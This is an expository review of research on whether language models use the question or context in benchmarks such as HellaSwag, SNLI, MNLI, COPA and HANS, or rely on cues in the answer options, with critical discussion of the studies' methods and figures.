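A larger model is better at estimating which texts people are likely to write. This helps it pick the right answer from the options alone if right and wrong options differ in how likely people are to write them.

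In HellaSwag, people wrote the right endings and the original GPT, a weak model by later standards, wrote most of the wrong ones. GPT would assign quite high probability to its own endings. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, it scored only 26.1% on HellaSwag even with the contexts, compared with 60.3% on SWAG, whose wrong endings came from a different model. A model that has learned much more about human writing can detect what is odd about GPT's endings.

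People wrote both solutions in PIQA, so the explanation must be different. One correct solution reads "Draw ghost faces on empty milk bottles, put a candle in each one." This sounds sensible even to a reader who doesn't know the task is to make Halloween lanterns. A wrong solution may describe something that wouldn't work for any purpose, and a model that knows more about objects can reject it. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the rise to surface cues and annotation artefacts, but their experiment can't separate these from background knowledge, which also improves with scale.

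Such knowledge helps little with WinoGrande's options. One item says that Kayla always wears sunscreen outdoors but Natalie doesn't, "because _ isn't concerned about getting neck wrinkles". Without the first part of the sentence, the model has to choose between "Kayla isn't concerned" and "Natalie isn't concerned", and knowledge about wrinkles doesn't help. In a Social IQa item about a woman called Tracy, the options are "giving", "selfish" and "very generous". Each describes many people, and the model can't tell which one describes Tracy without the story.

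### HellaSwag with the question deleted

Chizhov and colleagues looked at individual predictions as well as accuracy. They ran ten left-to-right models on HellaSwag's 10,042 validation items, first normally and then without the context. In one item the context is "Roof shingle removal: A man is sitting on a roof. He", and the endings are:

- "is using wrap to wrap a pair of skis."
- "is ripping level tiles off."
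- "is holding a Rubik's cube."
- "starts pulling up roofing on a roof." (correct)

When everything but the "He" was deleted, 68% of predictions stayed the same on average. The table gives the percentage of items for five of the models.

| Model | Same answer, right | Same answer, wrong | Right only with context | Right only without | Different wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 32 | 39 | 14 | 5 | 10 |
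| Llama 3.2 1B | 43 | 26 | 19 | 4 | 7 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 49 | 23 | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 60 | 12 | 24 | 2 | 3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 64 | 9 | 23 | 1 | 2 |

Answer-only accuracy, the sum of the first and fourth columns, ranges from 37% for Pythia to 65% for OLMo. All ten models answered the same 18% of the items correctly without the context.

Chizhov and colleagues also tested the eight smaller models with the context replaced by three sentences of "Lorem ipsum". Predictions stayed the same on 64% of items on average, compared with about 70% when the context was deleted. For Pythia, this share fell from 71% to 55%, but accuracy only fell from 37% to 36%. No other model's accuracy differed by more than about two points between the two methods. So answer-only accuracy on HellaSwag doesn't depend much on how researchers remove the context, although individual predictions do.

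### What an unchanged prediction can show

Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the question "does not play a decisive role" in about 68% of cases and that HellaSwag therefore can't accurately measure commonsense reasoning. The accuracy figures are good evidence that many items can be solved without the context, but the agreement figure is much weaker evidence that the models didn't use it.

If a model uses every context and is always right, but can also guess 65% of the answers from the endings alone, then removing the context will leave exactly 65% of its predictions unchanged. We should therefore expect high agreement between predictions with and without context from any good model on a test whose options reveal many of the answers.

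A prediction also records only which option scored highest. Without the context, a model might give the correct roofing ending a probability of 40% and the others 30%, 20% and 10%. With the context, it might give the correct ending 97%. The prediction is the same, but the context has removed nearly all the uncertainty. Researchers would have to compare the probabilities to detect this.

Without the context, OLMo was wrong on about 35% of the items. Adding the context corrected about two thirds of these errors and made a right answer wrong on only 1% of all items. Llama corrected a bit over a third of its errors this way, and Pythia less than a quarter. OLMo, the largest of the three, therefore made better use of the context, even though its answers with and without the context agreed slightly more often than theirs did.

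The repeated wrong answers are the best evidence for Chizhov and colleagues' view. When Llama picked a wrong ending with the context, it picked the same ending without the context about 70% of the time, and Pythia and OLMo did so at similar rates. If the errors were unrelated to how probable the endings were on their own, this would happen at most a third of the time. The wording of the endings clearly affects the models' answers even when they see the context.

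Agreement also depends on how the model answers. When OLMo saw all four endings at once and replied with a number, 50% of its answers stayed the same, down from 74%. Its full-input accuracy was nearly the same in both formats (86% and 87%), but its answer-only accuracy fell from 65% to 50%. Qwen's agreement barely changed, at 70% and 71%.

### Bad endings and memorised ones

Chizhov and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, check all the items to find out what was wrong with them.

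| Problem | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Context is ungrammatical | 39.7% |
| Correct ending is ungrammatical | 6.1% |
| At least one wrong ending is ungrammatical | 39.4% |
| Correct ending is nonsense | 1.5% |
| At least one wrong ending is nonsense | 84.5% |
| Another ending is as good as the correct one | 21.1% |
| All endings are nonsense | 4.1% |
| A different ending is better than the "correct" one | 3.7% |

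The gap between 1.5% and 84.5% suggests that rejecting nonsensical endings is an easy way to do well without the context. Part of the gap arises because each item has three wrong endings and only one right one. If nonsensical endings occurred independently, 84.5% would correspond to about 46% of individual wrong endings. Claude also saw the context and knew which ending was supposed to be correct, so it may have called some endings nonsense because they didn't fit the context. For example, holding a Rubik's cube is sensible in general but not while removing shingles. The 21.1% also matters for the repeated errors, because some of those "wrong" answers may have been reasonable.

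Another possible explanation for the agreement is contamination, meaning that the models saw the test items in training and memorised the answers. Chizhov and colleagues argue that this can't be the main reason, because memorising the answers would not make a model repeat its wrong ones. Pythia and two other models repeated more wrong answers than right ones.

The argument works for agreement but is less convincing for answer-only accuracy. Memorising an ending would make it more probable with or without its context, and a model could have read the WikiHow article that an ending came from without ever seeing HellaSwag. Hoffmann and colleagues provide better evidence. Gopher scored 57.0% on HellaSwag's endings alone, even though its developers had removed documents that overlapped significantly with the tests from its training data. Memorised test items are therefore unlikely to explain most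 of the effect.

GoldenSwag, the filtered version, keeps 1,525 of the 10,042 items. The filters first removed items with any of the errors above except nonsense in a wrong ending, then items whose endings differed greatly in length, and finally items that at least seven of the ten models answered correctly without the context. The smaller models' answer-only scores on the remaining items were below chance, but this isn't independent evidence that the cues are gone, because the last filter removed items based on these same models' correct guesses. A fair test would use models that weren't used for the filtering.

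### Dividing by the option's own probability

Instead of reporting an answer-only score separately, researchers can build the correction into the scoring. Pointwise mutual information compares an option's probability with and without the context:

PMI(option, context) = log [P(option | context) / P(option)]

It is the same division that contextual calibration applies to label words, but with the full text of the option. Take the premise that a shirt no longer has a hole, with two possible causes and invented probabilities:

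| | I patched the shirt | I bleached the shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the premise (per million) | 40 | 50 |
| Probability alone (per million) | 10 | 50 |
| Ratio | 4 | 1 |

Bleaching, the more common phrase in this example, gets the higher ordinary score. But the premise makes patching four times as probable without changing the probability of bleaching, so patching gets the higher PMI.

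By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals P(context | option) / P(context). The denominator is the same for every option, so PMI ranks the options by how probable each makes the context. This removes the advantage of common options, but it also removes legitimate background knowledge. If two explanations fit a story equally well and one is far more common in real life, the common one is usually the better answer, but PMI treats them as equal. A very improbable option can also win even if the context raises its probability by only a small absolute amount.

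Hoffmann and colleagues warn that PMI can lower accuracy for this reason. In their tests, the average log probability did best on most benchmarks. They recommend either using that average and reporting the gap to the answer-only baseline, or using PMI. An answer-only baseline is pointless with PMI because, without a context, the two probabilities are equal and every option scores zero.

A masked model has no exact equivalent. Researchers could subtract the pseudo-log-likelihood of the option alone from its score in context, but neither number is the log of a probability, so Bayes' rule doesn't apply to the difference.

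### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models, newer relatives of BERT, come closer. They also fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, but the share of tokens hidden in training varies randomly between none and all, while in BERT it is fixed. They can therefore start from a row of masks and write a whole text. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained one with 8 billion parameters, called LLaDA.

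To score an option of L tokens, LLaDA hides a random number l of them, predicts those from the context and the remaining tokens, and repeats this many times:

score = average of (L / l) × Σ log P(hidden token | context, visible tokens)

If l were always 1, the score would average out to the pseudo-log-likelihood of the option. Because l can be anything up to L, the model sometimes has to predict "San" without seeing "Francisco", and the score becomes a lower bound on the option's true log probability. The bound can be loose enough to affect results. *DUEL* (2026) calculates the exact probability for a fixed order of filling in the tokens. Doing this with a left-to-right order raised LLaDA's average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests by 4.2 points.

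These models do use a fully masked prompt to get the probability of an option without its context. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, replace the context with a row of masks of the same length and adjust the model's predictions with the result:

adjusted P ∝ P(option | context)^(1+w) / P(option | masks)^w

Taking logs gives the ordinary score plus w times the PMI, apart from a rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When w is zero, this is just the ordinary score, and the larger w is, the more an option's probability without the context counts against it. The method comes from image generation, where it makes a picture follow its description more closely. The paper describes its motivation as different from that of earlier work on calibrating language models.

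The method raised accuracy on all eight tests, but by very different amounts. OpenBookQA, a science test, rose from 27.0% to 34.2%, while HellaSwag went from 33.5% to 34.1% and PIQA from 60.3% to 60.4%. PIQA's small gain is surprising, given how much left-to-right models can infer from its answer options. The comparison doesn't include accuracy with the masked prompt alone, which would be an answer-only baseline and could be calculated from probabilities the method already computes.

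A row of masks is probably a better stand-in for a missing context than mock Latin, because LLaDA's training often included heavily masked text, unlike BERT's, which selected only 15% of positions. The advantage may be smaller in LLaDA's instruction-following version, since its fine-tuning masked only tokens in the response, never the prompt. Later work on text generation still uses the technique. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) runs the same model with the prompt or with masks in its place, while *Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking* (2025) objects that a fixed masked input can't adapt as the model becomes more certain about parts of the text.

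*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA's successor ranks options by a score based on the model's confidence instead of the bound. This score works better on multiple-choice tests but isn't an estimate of probability. The model reaches 76.6% on HellaSwag. Researchers could still compute this score with the prompt masked to get an answer-only baseline, but the difference between the scores with and without the prompt would no longer be an estimate of PMI.

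## Whether models given the whole input use the context

A high hypothesis-only score does not show whether a model trained on both sentences relies on the same cues. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger compare this to a person learning a task from examples that contain give-aways. If the relevant part of each example is missing, the person can succeed only by using the give-aways, but someone who sees the full examples may still learn to do the task properly.

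Deleting the premise only at test time can't show whether a model uses it, because the deletion also makes the input unfamiliar to the model (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*). Most tests of reliance therefore keep both parts of the input and alter one, or compare items that contain a cue with items that don't.

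### Scrambled words

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI in the usual way and then scrambled the test items. For each item they generated 100 random orders, shuffling the premise and the hypothesis separately so that no word stayed in its original position. One premise became "restaurants and use feet of fashionable lie the in Boats within bars daily". The model still correctly labeled this premise as entailing a scrambled hypothesis about boats near bars and restaurants.

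RoBERTa's accuracy on the normal items was 90.6%. For 98.7% of items, at least one of the 100 orders produced the right label. This second figure is a maximum over 100 attempts, although the paper describes it as an increase in accuracy, and picking the successful order requires already knowing the label. A model that guessed at random among three labels would score almost 100% on this measure, because the probability of being wrong 100 times in a row is (2/3)¹⁰⁰.

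The increase shows that RoBERTa's answers depend partly on word order. A model that ignored word order would give every order of an item the same label, so its maximum accuracy would also be 90.6%. The extra eight points come from items where changing the order changed RoBERTa's answer.

Other figures in the paper make it possible to estimate RoBERTa's ordinary accuracy on scrambled text. On items it had originally got right, an average of 70.7% of the orders produced the right label. On items it had got wrong but that at least one order fixed, the average was 38.3%. If the first group makes up 90.6% of the test and the second about 8%, accuracy on one random order is

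0.906 × 70.7 + 0.081 × 38.3 ≈ 67%

Scrambling the words lowers RoBERTa's accuracy by about 23 points but leaves it far above chance. Some of the remaining accuracy probably comes from contextless cues, since a word like "nobody" is still in the hypothesis after shuffling, and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI hypotheses alone score about 60%. But the words of the premise are still there too, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the premise and the hypothesis each contribute.

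The maximum is even less informative on harder data. On the first round of the adversarial test by Nie and colleagues, RoBERTa scored 45.6% on unscrambled items, and the maximum was 89.7%. Even for the items it labelled correctly when unscrambled, only 39.2% of the scrambled orders produced the right label, which is close to chance.

Sinha and colleagues also asked two experts to label 200 scrambled items, and the experts got 58.1% and 37.8% right. The paper contrasts this with RoBERTa's performance, but the 200 items were all selected from those RoBERTa had labelled correctly, so its score had to be 100%. The experts' scores still show that scrambled items are hard for people.

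In a final experiment, they trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled text. Accuracy on normal items stayed about the same (90.8% versus 90.5%), while the maximum over 100 orders fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. A maximum so close to one third suggests that the new model gives nearly all scrambled text the same label. RoBERTa can evidently learn to tell scrambled text from normal text, but ordinary training on MNLI never penalises it for answering both the same way.

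In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested BERT without fine-tuning by having it predict the last word of 34 two-sentence items from a study of human language processing. In one item, the first sentence says that a man caught a pass and scored another touchdown, and the second says he enjoyed nothing more than "a good game of ___", where the expected word is "football". Ettinger then shuffled the first sentence, cut the second down to the two words before the blank, or did both.

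| Input to BERT-large | Expected word ranked first | Expected word in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.3% | 52.9% |
| First sentence shuffled | 17.4% | 39.2% |
| Second sentence cut | 17.6% | 32.4% |
| Both | 10.0% | 21.3% |

Shuffling halved the number of items on which BERT's first choice was correct, but only from 12 to about 6 of the 34. Many of the items it still got right contain a distinctive word, such as "touchdown" for football or "checkmate" for chess.

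In one intact item that BERT-large got wrong, Pablo wants to cut lumber for shelves in the first sentence and asks to borrow something from his neighbour in the second. The model's top five predictions were "car", "house", "room", "truck" and "apartment". All five are things one might borrow, so they fit the second sentence, but none would help him cut lumber. BERT clearly uses some context, but the first sentence had little visible effect here.

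### Rewritten premises

A more direct test is to keep the hypothesis and rewrite the premise so that the correct label changes. A model that ignores the premise will give the same answer both times, so it can't get both right.

Srikanth and Rudinger changed the premises of SNLI test items to see whether RoBERTa-base, which scored 91% on SNLI with both sentences, used them. They selected items that either a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a bag-of-words classifier had got right, because these were the most likely to contain cues. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, the girl walks the ox in a green field, so the label is contradiction. In the new premise, she sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, so the label is entailment.

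One researcher edited 50 items for each of the six possible label changes, and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended answer. Their agreement was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on the edited items.

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
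| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%. RoBERTa must have been using the premise on most of these items, even though it was trained on a dataset full of hypothesis cues. A full-input bag-of-words classifier scored only 16%, so the edits hadn't simply introduced new words that give the answer away. (The 16% is partly a result of the selection, since some of the items were there because this classifier had got the original version right.)

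The paper describes accuracy as "consistently" above 70%, but it was 42% for the change from neutral to entailment. With 50 items, the standard error is only 7 points. Perhaps RoBERTa still predicted neutral because of an added detail, even after the premise confirmed that detail. The paper doesn't test this.

The other 300 items came from a related task called defeasible inference, in which a third sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if a man is sitting in a dim restaurant, the hypothesis that he is eating becomes less likely when we learn that he is browsing a menu. A RoBERTa model scored 65% when given only the third sentence, compared with 82% when given the full input. When Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote the hypothesis so that the third sentence had the opposite effect, the full-input model was right on about 75% of items. It remained highly confident in the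 old answer on a small group of them, which they attribute to strong cues that outweighed the context.

They conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", meaning that a high score suggests a full-input model might be ignoring the context but doesn't show that it does. The results support this conclusion better than they support the paper's title. RoBERTa was wrong on roughly a quarter of the edited items, compared with 9% of ordinary SNLI items, so the cues probably affected some answers.

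### Premises from other items

Editing 600 items by hand is slow. Elazar and colleagues automated the test by replacing each premise with one from a randomly chosen item. If "The other men were shuffled around" follows the premise "The dog barked", the label should be neutral because the sentences are unrelated. They took the items that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction, tried five random premises for each and measured how often the answer changed, a percentage they call the model's attentiveness.

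The method assumes that random pairs are unrelated. The researchers checked 50 from each dataset by hand, and the original answer was wrong for every pair they checked from MNLI, WANLI and RTE. They dropped SNLI because only 70% of its random pairs were neutral. In SNLI, both sentences are taken to describe the same photo, so a sentence about a man pointing at a chalkboard contradicts one about a person with a big bag walking over rough ground.

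| Model | Accuracy on MNLI | Answers changed, MNLI | Answers changed, WANLI | Answers changed, RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 83.5% | 74.6% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| BERT-large | 86.3% | 64.3% | 99.8% | 100% |
| RoBERTa-base | 86.8% | 73.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.1% | 69.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
| DeBERTa-base | 90.0% | 78.8% | 99.5% | 97.0% |
| DeBERTa-large | 91.3% | 68.6% | 99.4% | 100% |

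RoBERTa-large kept its answer on 30% of the MNLI pairs when the premise was replaced with one unrelated to the hypothesis. In all three model families, the larger model was more accurate on MNLI but changed its answer less often after the replacement.

Cues in the hypothesis may explain the difference between datasets. Hypothesis-only classifiers reach about 60% on MNLI, about 25 points above the majority baseline, but no more than about 10 points above it on WANLI and RTE. RTE is also an easier test of attentiveness because it has only two labels. The RTE test covers only items that the model labelled as entailment, and a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so even crude word matching would change the answer. This can't fully explain the difference, though, because WANLI has the same three labels as MNLI.

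A model's attentiveness may also depend on how many unrelated sentence pairs it saw in training. Most MNLI pairs are on the same topic, so a model trained on them has seen few unrelated ones. Adding random pairs labelled neutral to the training data of T5-large, which reads the whole input and then generates an answer, raised its attentiveness from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on normal items stayed at 89.3%. The original model may have relied on cues mainly when the premise was no help, in which case its 71.5% attentiveness would overstate how often cues decide its answers on normal items.

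Elazar and colleagues present their conclusion as more nuanced than Srikanth and Rudinger's, saying that reliance on cues depends on the dataset and the model. RoBERTa-base is the only model both studies tested, and the results were almost identical. The model was right on 73.3% of the edited SNLI items and changed its answer on 73.4% of the random MNLI pairs. The match is partly coincidence, since the datasets and items differ. Still, much of the disagreement is over whether to emphasise the three quarters of cases in which the model responded to the premise or the quarter in which it didn't.

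They also report that reading comprehension models were attentive more than 95% of the time, even though question-only baselines on the same tests scored as high as 98.5%. Those baselines aren't comparable to one given only a hypothesis, because they still received an unrelated passage with the correct answer inserted at a random point. A model might find that answer because it doesn't belong in the passage, so the result may be weaker evidence than it seems that models can ignore very strong cues.

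GPT-3, a left-to-right model, used the context less as the number of solved examples in its prompt grew. It changed its answer on 92.9% of the random MNLI pairs with no examples and on 62.0% with nine, while its accuracy on normal items rose from 53.7% to 77.4%. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised some of the test data, but they couldn't check because they had no access to its training text.

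### Items with and without contextless cues

Kavumba and colleagues left the items unchanged and split them into two groups by whether they contained a contextless cue. They counted an item as containing one if most of their classifiers trained on hypotheses or answer options alone got it right. They then trained RoBERTa-large to answer by filling in a blank and compared its full-input accuracy on the two groups. For SNLI and MNLI, they trained it on only 16 examples per label.

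| Test | Training examples | With cues | Without cues | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 48 | 82.2% | 67.1% | 15.1 |
| MNLI, matched | 48 | 69.5% | 38.6% | 30.9 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 48 | 72.0% | 41.5% | 30.5 |
| COPA | 16 | 77.0% | 77.4% | −0.4 |
| COPA | 32 | 77.7% | 76.8% | 0.9 |
| COPA | 64 | 80.2% | 78.1% | 2.1 |

Kavumba and colleagues conclude from the 15-point gap on SNLI between items with and without cues that the model exploits contextless cues. But RoBERTa still scored 67.1% on the items without cues, twice the rate for guessing. Most of the hypothesis-only classifiers got these items wrong, so a model that followed the same cues would do very badly on them. RoBERTa's score is therefore good evidence that it used the premise. The gap is compatible with some reliance on cues, but items that are easy for a hypothesis-only classifier may be easier for other reasons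 too.

Unlike the results on SNLI, COPA and HANS (a test of word overlap), the two MNLI splits depend on the classifier whose hypothesis-only accuracy of 90.1% is disputed. Only about a tenth of the MNLI items count as having no cues. If the classifier also had access to the premises, these would be items that an ordinary RoBERTa gets wrong, many of them hard or mislabelled, and the 31-point gap would not be evidence about cues. Elazar and colleagues got only 59.7% when they trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI hypotheses, which is another reason to give the two MNLI rows little weight.

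On COPA, the gap was at most two points with up to 32 training examples, so contextless cues hardly mattered.

The study also looked for cues in COPA that help only when the model sees the question. The researchers shuffled the words within each answer option, and RoBERTa still averaged 78%. They classed the items that most models solved with shuffled options as containing "context cues". On the remaining items (about 90 out of 500), the prompted model scored 54% to 58% with the words in their normal order, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

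They take this as evidence that the model relies on superficial cues, but shuffled options keep most of their meaning. In one item, a host cancels a party, and the options are that she worried she would catch the flu or that she was certain she had it. A reader could often connect "cancelled" with "certain" and "had" even in the wrong order, and that connection is part of what the test is supposed to measure. The split also groups together the items that were hardest for RoBERTa, so a low score on that group is expected.

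### When the words of the two sentences overlap

A model that uses the premise may still use it badly. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", and contains every word of it. "The actor was paid by the judge" also contains every word of "The actor paid the judge" but doesn't imply it. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap would get only the first example right.

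McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to detect this habit. They used templates to generate 30,000 pairs in which all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. In half of them the premise implies the hypothesis and in the other half it doesn't. The pairs cover three increasingly specific patterns:

- The words overlap in any order, as in the example with the judge and the actor.
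- The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, such as "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced".
- The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

BERT-base, trained on MNLI, correctly classified nearly all the pairs labelled entailment but scored far below the 50% chance level on the others. It scored 0% on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer called the judge". It scored 39% on pairs whose first sentence joins two nouns with "and", such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" followed by "The actor saw the doctor".

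MNLI has few examples that would train BERT not to predict entailment from word overlap. Among training pairs whose words overlap, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 labeled as entailment and only 261 that were not. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation. Adding HANS-style pairs to the training data reduced the problem, which suggests that BERT could learn the difference.

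Kavumba and colleagues got similar results with their prompted RoBERTa-large. After training on 48 MNLI examples, it scored 98.7% on the HANS pairs labelled entailment and 7.4% on the others, close to what a model would get by always answering "entailment". After training on SNLI, it scored 91.3% and 31.7%.

They also shuffled the words of the HANS pairs and report that the model barely changed its predictions. This is true of the model trained on MNLI, but the SNLI model fell from 57.0% to 16.7% on the pairs of the first pattern where the answer isn't entailment, so it had been using word order to some extent. The 57.0% varied by about 18 points between training runs, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

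A HANS sentence like "The lawyer called the judge" gives no clue to the label by itself, because the nouns fit either role equally well. BERT therefore most likely chose its answer by comparing the two sentences and finding the same words in both. This is a different fault from ignoring the context, although HANS results are sometimes taken as further proof that models do that. A model that relies on shared words would also do almost perfectly on the random-premise test, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, because two random sentences rarely share many words.

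### Are rotten apples edible?

The tests of HANS and edited premises mostly concern models trained on inference data. Do and Pavlick (2021), in *Are Rotten Apples Edible?*, tested whether masked models without fine-tuning can use a sentence of context to override what they normally associate with an object. Their test set contains 2,176 pairs like this one:

- "Zeke says that the apple is delicious. The apple is ___." (edible)
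- "Zeke says that the apple is rotten. The apple is ___." (inedible)

The model chooses between "edible" and "inedible" each time, according to which is more probable in the blank.

The researchers designed the pairs around BERT-large's predictions. They first found words that BERT-large predicted after both "The apple is" and "The apple is not", since it seemed to associate these with apples regardless of context. Crowd workers suggested contrasting words, and the researchers kept only those to which BERT-large assigned a lower probability. Workers then wrote the first sentences, which differ by one word, and others removed pairs that were ambiguous or could be solved by matching synonyms.

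| Model | Usual association correct | Exception correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 89.8% | 18.4% | 54.1% |
| BERT-base | 83.0% | 23.1% | 53.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 81.3% | 29.2% | 55.3% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 77.7% | 32.4% | 55.1% |
| People | 91.1% | 90.2% | 90.7% |

Because of the filter, BERT-large would score 100% on the usual associations and 0% on the exceptions if it ignored the first sentence. With that sentence included, it chose the exception in 18.4% of the cases where the exception was right and 10.2% of the cases where it was wrong, so the sentence affected its answers, but not very usefully.

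RoBERTa and ALBERT seem to do better on exceptions, but the pairs weren't designed around their preferences. When Do and Pavlick kept only the pairs on which RoBERTa-large preferred the usual association, it scored 91.1% on the usual cases and 18.9% on the exceptions, almost the same as BERT-large. ALBERT-xxlarge still got 32.4% of the exceptions right after similar filtering.

Do and Pavlick's conclusion that the models recall associations "in a context-agnostic manner" fairly describes how BERT-large handles these pairs, which the researchers selected because the model's default answer would be wrong half the time. A few defaults account for many of the worst errors. BERT-large preferred the word "empty" in 13 of the 20 exceptions on which it was most confidently wrong. The conclusion is too strong as a general claim about masked models, because BERT's predictions changed a great deal when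 Ettinger shuffled or removed parts of the context.

Performance was much better on the edited SNLI premises, where RoBERTa-base overcame a misleading hypothesis about three quarters of the time. The main difference is probably training, since RoBERTa had learned to compare two sentences from about 550,000 labelled pairs, while the models in the exceptions test had only learned to predict missing words. When Do and Pavlick fine-tuned BERT-base on about 2,000 of their own sentences, half of them exceptions, it improved only slightly on new exceptions. Training on exceptions alone helped more, but made BERT-base worse on the usual associations.

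### Larger models and multiple-choice questions

A contrast set is a collection of similar items with different correct answers, which a model can't solve by following the same cue every time. People or language models usually write the items, which is expensive and can introduce new biases. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) instead built a contrast set of 820 questions from six existing commonsense datasets on which models score well from the options alone. They found no sign that the 12 large language models they tested relied on choices-only shortcuts when given both the question and the options. They conclude that such shortcuts can't be the only reason for high positions on leaderboards.

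*Choices Speak Louder than Questions* is more pessimistic. It describes how the options tend to influence a model's decision more than the question does, and proposes a score based on how much the question shifts the options' probabilities. The two papers may both be right, because they measure different things. An option's wording can raise its probability on every item without determining which option the model chooses, and a contrast set detects only the cases where the model answers wrongly. Chizhov and colleagues found on HellaSwag that the effect of wording also depends on how the model answers.

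### Cues that no partial baseline can find

Readers can make too much of a high contextless baseline, but a low one can also mislead them, as Feng and colleagues showed with two altered versions of SNLI.

For the first, they copied every item three times, once with each label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" then appears with the premises "Entailment", "Neutral" and "Contradiction". A hypothesis-only classifier can't do better than 33.3%, while a model that sees both parts can score 100% by reading the label. A premise-only baseline would reveal the problem.

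The second version hides the label from that baseline too. Each premise gets one of three code words (A, C or E), each hypothesis gets one of three others (B, D or F), and the combination determines the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

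Every code word occurs once with each label, so neither half of the code predicts anything alone. If the dataset consists of just these nine combinations, both partial baselines score 33.3%, and a model can score 100% by memorising the table. The context gain would be 66.7 points, although the model had made no inferences at all. (If the code words are attached to real SNLI sentences, a hypothesis-only classifier still finds the usual cues in the rest of the hypothesis, but it can't find the code.)

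Nobody builds a real test this way, but word overlap in MNLI works on the same principle.

Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real SNLI, where adding the premise's last noun raised BERT's hypothesis-only score from 70.1% to 74.6%. The gain equals about 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. In one item, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The premise describes a boy smiling at a camera, so the label is contradiction. Many SNLI photos show people smiling at the camera, so BERT can learn to associate "camera" with contradiction when the hypothesis mentions crying.

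The paper classifies the improvement as an artefact because the extra noun "appears useless to humans". That seems right for the camera example, at least if the goal is to infer something from the premise as a whole. It is less convincing for another example, where the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys". A person who saw only these could reasonably guess that the train is a toy, so some of the 4.5 points may come from legitimate use of the premise.

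## How models reason when they see only the options

When a model picks the right option without seeing the question, the test may contain a giveaway, or the model may have made an informed guess from knowledge that the test is supposed to measure. A fine-tuned BERT outputs only a score for each option, which doesn't show how it arrived at that score. Large generative models can write out their reasoning, so most of the evidence comes from them, and only part of it applies to masked models.

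### Memory, comparison and guessing the question

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four left-to-right models only the answer options and asked for the letter of the correct one. They used HellaSwag, ARC (school science questions) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), with 5 to 25 solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy significantly exceeded the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. LLaMA-2 70B had the largest gain, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline. Gopher had scored about the same on HellaSwag from the likelihood of the endings alone.

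To test for memorisation, the researchers kept the question but removed whatever distinguished the options. The model saw four copies of the correct answer, four blanks or no options, and still had to name the right letter. Only one result beat the majority baseline, and only slightly. This is good evidence that the models hadn't memorised the letters, but weaker evidence that they hadn't memorised the answers. A model that remembered the text of the right answer, but not its letter, couldn't use that memory to choose between four identical copies, but could still find the answer in a normal list.

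They then asked whether models judge each option by itself or compare the options, for example by picking the only even number. To test this, they had the models label each option true or false separately. If a model called two options true and one of them was correct, it got half a point, as if it had guessed between the two. If it called none true, it got a quarter of a point. On ARC and MMLU, the models did better when they saw all the options together, which suggests that they compared them. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with separate judgements.

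The true-or-false format may exaggerate the benefit of comparing options, because it discards the model's ranking of them. Suppose a model assigns the four options probabilities of 45%, 30%, 20% and 10% of being true. It labels them all false and gets a quarter of a point, although it would have chosen the 45% option from a list.

A fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa normally scores each option separately, so it can't compare options to find the odd one out. Evidence that large models compare options, or work out the question from the whole set, therefore doesn't explain a masked language model's answer-only score.

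In the last experiment, each model wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as answering directly. The two methods tended to succeed on the same items, but the agreement was only moderate (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.32), so the models probably used other strategies too.

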